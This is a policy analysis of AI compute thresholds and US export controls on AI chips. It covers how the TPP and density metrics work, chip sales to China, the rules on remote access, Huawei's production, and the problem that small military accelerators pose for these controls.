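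Small models can take more compute to train than much larger ones, which weakens another common argument against compute thresholds. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), from Cohere, a company that develops language models, lists small models that beat much larger ones, including Llama 3 8B against Falcon 180B and Aya 23 8B against BLOOM 176B. But it compares the models by parameter count, not training compute. BLOOM's training run used about 366 billion tokens, which works out at 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3 8B is 22 times smaller but took almost twice as much compute, because it was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Falcon 180B did use about five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B, so that pair supports Cohere's point. But when a small model performs well because of a very long training run, a compute threshold accounts for that training and a limit on size would not.

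### A first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of the criticism. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the Commission's guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy", though the most suitable one at present. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes using training compute only to decide which models to test. Restrictions would depend on the test results, so the developer of a large but harmless model would have to do only some testing.

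The main alternative to a training-compute threshold is to test every new model. Suppose, for illustration, that a full set of tests costs $1 million. Testing 1,000 new models would then cost $1 billion, while testing only the 20 trained with the most compute would cost $20 million. Transformer argues that universal testing would crush start-ups and leave the market to the largest companies. Other simple filters, such as the number of users, can only be applied after a model is released.

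California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI bill SB 1047 in September 2024, questioning whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations at all. But a year later he signed SB 53, which uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.

Transformer leaves open whether thresholds should rise or fall over time. Much of the dispute seems to come from confusing two purposes that need opposite answers. To catch dangers when they first appear, a regulator should keep the threshold close to the largest training runs, which have grown about fivefold a year. Starting from 10²⁵, that threshold would reach 2.5 × 10²⁶ after two years. If the regulator instead wants to track a known danger as it spreads, the threshold should fall as fast as the compute needed, perhaps threefold a year, which would bring it to 1.1 × 10²⁴ over the same period. DeepSeek V3 fell below the EU threshold.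 This matters little for catching new dangers, because GPT-4 had already been in public use for 21 months when V3 was released, but it would matter a great deal for tracking known ones if GPT-4 had turned out to be dangerous.

### The alternatives and their costs

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP would free Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption of systemic risk and leave officials more time for the newest models, but it would also exempt more capable models from that presumption. Lowering the threshold would Impose duties meant for the largest companies on many small ones. If the EU had divided its 2023 threshold by three each year, it would stand at about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by the end of 2026. An 8-billion-parameter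 model trained on 15 trillion tokens, for about $1 million, would exceed that. Frequent changes in either direction make it harder for developers to plan.

Capability tests measure what regulators care about, and they work however the developer achieved the result. But they need skilled staff, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect. The tests also come after the developer has paid for training, and a new tool or a larger inference budget can make the results out of date. A regulator could save money by giving every new model a short automated test and fully testing only the high scorers, but a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would then have a reason to keep its scores down.

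Rules based on a company's size or revenue, such as Illinois's SB 315, avoid the need to count operations. They can cover all of a large developer's models, including small distilled ones, and revenue is easy to audit. But they could miss a start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales, which could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP or more. SB 53, which combines compute and revenue tests, would require that start-up to publish a report with the model and disclose serious incidents, but not to publish a safety framework.

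*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes limits meant to be low enough to stop progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those above 10²² FLOP, and require oversight of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a hidden cluster of that size would be little use for a forbidden run.

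These rules would be very restrictive. The ban would have stopped DeepSeek V3 as well as GPT-4, and monitoring would start at runs that cost about $14,000 in chip time, which many university groups can afford. Like other compute limits, these would also become less effective as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough in 4.2 years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research that makes training more efficient, which would mean policing ideas and small experiments as well as large clusters.

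## Export controls when there are many kinds of AI chip

Laws based on training compute apply to models. The United States also controls who can get the hardware to build and run them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licences to export the fastest chips to China and some other countries. BIS measures a chip by its arithmetic speed, whatever its type, so the rules cover GPUs, TPUs and most newer designs. But arithmetic speed is only part of what makes a chip useful for AI.

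### How the rules define a controlled chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the official list of controlled goods, defines it as twice the peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. Manufacturers count a multiply-and-add as two operations, so TPP is normally the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts.

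A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is controlled. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, more than three times the limit. At 16 bits it is half as fast, so its TPP is the same. The slowest NPU allowed in a Copilot+ laptop performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 40 × 8, or 320, a fifteenth of the limit.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only logic circuits made with modern, non-flat transistors. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is in the most strictly controlled class if its density is 5.92 or more. Without this rule, a buyer could replace one controlled chip with several smaller, equally efficient ones. A second class covers some less dense data-centre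 chips. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt from both classes if their makers don't design or market them for data centres, so neither class covers the chips in phones and ordinary laptops.

The first version of the controls, from October 2022, also depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with others. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original criteria with simpler ones based on TPP and density, and these covered the H800.

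### What the measure leaves out

Memory bandwidth is the largest omission from the basic definition. It limits how fast a chip can generate an answer for one user, but it does not affect TPP.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second × bits | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPU in a Copilot+ laptop | 40 × 8 | 320 | about 0.1 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
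| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 × 16 | 20,800 | 6.0 |
| Google TPU v7 | 4,614 × 8 | 36,912 | 7.4 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP is only 15% of the H100's, but its memory is faster. With an 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, the H20 could write up to 500 tokens a second for a single user and the H100 about 420. With many users and short conversations, the H100 can produce nearly seven times as many tokens in total, because its arithmetic units are not fully busy until there are about 295 users, compared with 37 for the H20, by the break-even formula for batching. TPP is therefore a fair measure of a chip's value for training and for serving large batches, but a poor one for long conversations, where reading each user's cache takes most of the time. The US government imposed a separate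 licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also controls some memory directly. A rule it issued in December 2024 restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. The limit is 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the memory package. In a 120-square-millimetre package, the newest HBM, at 1,638 gigabytes per second, would score almost 14, and a phone's low-power memory, at 51 gigabytes per second, would score 0.4. The rule doesn't apply separately to HBM that is already packaged with a processor.

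Sparsity is easier to deal with because, under the list, a chip's TPP is its value for dense matrices, so Nvidia's doubled figures for 2:4 sparsity make no difference. But the rule also ignores any real ability to skip zeros. A chip that performed 500 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second would have a TPP of 4,000. If it could skip half the multiplications in a pruned model without delay, it would do the work of an ordinary chip with a TPP of 8,000. Existing hardware gains much less, so the omission matters little so far. It would matter more if designers learned to exploit irregular patterns of zeros with little overhead.

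Lower precision has a similar effect. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 can do 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,200 trillion 4-bit ones. As developers learn to run models at 4 bits with little loss of accuracy, a chip at the limit produces more answers than it did when BIS set that limit.

### Sales of H200s to China

For most of the period since 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse licences to sell the best chips to China. On 15 January 2026, it introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, the H200 qualifies easily and AMD's MI325X only just qualifies. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't qualify, because they perform about 9,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a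 second, which gives them a TPP of 36,000.

This part of the rules now covers memory speed, but only for DRAM. Groq and Cerebras chips rely on SRAM instead, which a DRAM limit does not cover, though they would still have to meet the TPP limit. Rules written around one kind of chip generally have this problem, since each new kind may have a different bottleneck.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the licences' conditions: sales to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to US customers for domestic use or reduce supply for Americans, buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Chips that passed through the United States on the way to China also faced a 25% tariff.

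The United States approved many more AI chips for China than were delivered. House committee records show that BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". China's government restricted imports to encourage companies to buy domestic processors. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

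Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia said on 17 November it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. So for most of 2026, Chinese policy limited these sales at least as much as American policy did.

Even the smaller deliveries are significant. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about a month. A run the size of Grok 4's would take the same chips four years.

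### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent computing time on a chip instead of importing it. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed that the licence requirement for shipments to Chinese-headquartered companies applies to their subsidiaries anywhere in the world (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But this covered chips sent to those companies, not computing time they rented from somebody else.

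A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rented access to AI chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count together towards this limit. Sites that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. It also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent company.

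A limit of 12 million TPP per site allows about 760 H100s. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, that many chips could repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run in just over four months, but would need more than 50 years for a run the size of Grok 4's. The limit is therefore low enough to stop frontier training at any one site.

The limit on rented hardware is less strict for inference. The daily cost that DeepSeek reported in early 2025 implies that it used an average of about 1,800 H800s to serve all its users, so 760 similar chips would have handled around two-fifths of the service. If more efficient models cut the compute needed for a given quality of answer threefold each year, in two years 760 H100s will do what takes 6,800 today. Small models thus weaken a fixed limit on rented hardware much as they weaken a fixed training threshold.

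### China's own accelerators

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads and the chip divisions of Alibaba and Baidu also sell or use their own. The market research firm IDC counted about 2.7 million AI accelerators sold in China in 2024, of which Chinese companies supplied some 820,000, or 30%. In the first half of 2025 their share was about 35%. Their share of computing power was probably lower than their share of units, because most of their chips were weaker than Nvidia's.

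Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has a TPP of about 12,000, three-quarters of the H200's, and memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second, two-thirds of the H200's. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix system, with 384 chips, had about 1.7 times the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack and used nearly four times the power. The extra power use is less of a handicap in China, which has been adding generating capacity quickly, than in places where electricity is scarce.

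Developers have trained large models on Chinese chips, but inference seems easier to move to them than training. Huawei's researchers reported in May 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Zhipu has also disclosed training on Huawei hardware. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Ascend chips, then used Nvidia chips for training and Huawei's for inference. A month later, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp together with software to run it on Huawei and Cambricon chips.

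Chinese chipmakers' bigger weakness is output. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 22 times as much computing power as Huawei did. Chinese factories can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so they make advanced chips with older ones, which takes more steps and usually yields fewer working chips. They are also short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next chip, the Ascend 950PR, would use HBM of its own design, with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, a third of that of Nvidia's H200.

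Estimates of this output are uncertain. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei shipped an estimated 132,000 H100-equivalents in the final quarter alone, which would be more than 132,000 physical chips because an Ascend chip is weaker than an H100. Kessler's figure may have been too low, but Huawei had a stock of processor dies made in Taiwan, and chips assembled from those don't show what Chinese factories can produce.

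#### Did the controls help Huawei?

Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang argued for years that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese competitors. The timing of Cambricon's growth is consistent with this. In the first half of 2025, when Chinese companies could not count on getting Nvidia's chips, Cambricon's revenue was more than 40 times that of a year earlier. Engineers who have to use Ascend chips also write the missing software, which makes the chips more attractive to the next customer.

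But China was trying to replace foreign chips before the controls. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019. And when Washington allowed H200 sales in 2026, Beijing held most of the chips at the border. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, as saying that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping. At its late-2025 rate, Huawei would need more than a year to ship as much arithmetic power as the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have. A government that gives up so much compute to protect its own industry would probably have supported that industry without the controls, so the controls explain only part of the industry's growth.

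People who think the controls work point to the small output, which is stronger evidence because a 22-fold gap in shipments is far larger than the likely errors in the estimates. Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of control as one. Restrictions on finished chips give Huawei customers, while restrictions on chip-making machines and HBM limit how many chips it can make. Huang can therefore be right about the first kind while supporters of the controls are right about the second. If Chinese factories overcome the shortage of memory and advanced machines, the restrictions on finished chips will have left them a large market that Nvidia would find hard to win back.

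### Small accelerators in drones

Some military uses of AI need very little compute. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that carried a small Chinese computer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. Companies also use these modules in robots, cameras and farm machines. Ukrainian investigators had earlier found an older Jetson module in Russia's Lancet drone. The drone software company Auterion said in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a contract with the US Defense Department.

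These computers mainly process video. Electronic jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator shortly before impact. An onboard computer lets the operator select a target while the link still works, then tracks the target and steers the drone towards it. When satellite navigation fails, some drones also find their position by comparing the ground below with stored images. The Ukrainian agency said that the V2U could find and choose targets by itself. This claim is more serious, and it comes from one side in a war, so the evidence for it is weaker than the physical evidence that the module was on board.

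A small network for finding objects in images might take about 9 billion operations per frame, or 0.27 trillion a second at 30 frames a second. The processor in Auterion's kit can do about 2.3 trillion 8-bit operations a second, eight times as many, and has a TPP of 18. The fastest Orin module has a dense TPP of about 1,100, less than a quarter of the 4,800 limit, and Nvidia sells it for devices, not data centres. The main chip controls therefore cover neither processor.

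Lowering the limit would not solve this, because a limit low enough to include Auterion's processor would also cover every new laptop and most new phones. Governments have to rely instead on rules based on the buyer and the use. For example, the United States bans exports of most electronics to Russia, whatever their speed, and restricts sales to military users elsewhere. Such rules are hard to enforce for cheap parts that shops sell to the public in large numbers. The controls on data-centre chips may still affect military AI that depends on large models, such as the analysis of huge collections of satellite images or advanced cyber operations, but they can do little to restrict systems such as a camera that follows a vehicle.

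### Many designers, few factories

The definition of a controlled chip does not depend on the chip's type, which would help BIS supervise dozens of designs, some from companies with no experience of export law. The list names graphics processors, tensor processors, neural processors, in-memory processors and several others, and applies the same arithmetic to each. A new company has to calculate two numbers, and BIS doesn't need a new rule for each invention.

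Checking those numbers is more work, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has passed much of it to chip factories, called foundries. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out the checks that foundries and packaging companies must make. A company exporting an advanced logic chip must presume that it is a controlled data-centre processor. The company can overcome the presumption if a designer that BIS has approved or authorised supplies figures showing otherwise. Under the August 2026 version of the list, it could also show that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, provided that the foundry packaged the chip outside China and other embargoed countries or an approved packager did the work. The limit is higher in later years for chips without HBM. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a foundry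 can usually identify a powerful chip from its size and manufacturing process without understanding the design.

The designer's identity matters a great deal under this system. Until the end of 2026, a designer can be authorised if it is headquartered in Taiwan or a listed friendly country and gives the foundry certain information to pass on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). After that, it must also have applied for full approval, and its temporary status lasts 180 days from the application. BIS had planned to introduce this requirement about eight months earlier, but its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed it.

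The November rule removed some of the other ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers in Israel, among other places, can't become authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. This is the main drawback of having many designers under the present system. A start-up with a harmless chip may have to wait for an official in Washington to approve it, while Nvidia and other established companies have staff to handle the forms. Strict oversight could therefore reduce the variety of chips.

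Oversight remains feasible as long as the designers share a few suppliers and a few owners hold most of the finished chips. An inspector who gets accurate records from those companies can track most of the world's data-centre compute, whether it comes from five designers or 50. Those records don't cover chips that Chinese companies design and make in China with Chinese memory. A second supply chain outside American influence matters more for export controls than another 20 designers that use TSMC.

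### Checking where a chip is

Records show who bought a chip but not necessarily where it is a year later. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require controlled chips to support location checks, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring such checks.

One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A server at a known place sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area, often enough to identify the country but not the building.

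Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind, which customers could install to track their chips. An optional tool is useful to honest owners, but it can't settle a dispute about a dishonest owner. A requirement would also have to cover AMD, Google, Amazon and every new designer whose chips exceed the limit, and each would need a key that is hard to extract. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible security risks in the H20, including location tracking, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. Customers in other countries may share those worries.

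According to BIS's summary, its November rule relies on data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers, rather than on location checks. Investigating customers is probably the better way to control remote access, since a location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia but can't identify the company renting it. Location checks are better suited to finding chips that have moved to another country. To test how well they do this, BIS could choose a few thousand exported chips at random, check their locations electronically, and send inspectors to a sample of the sites to see whether the chips were there.
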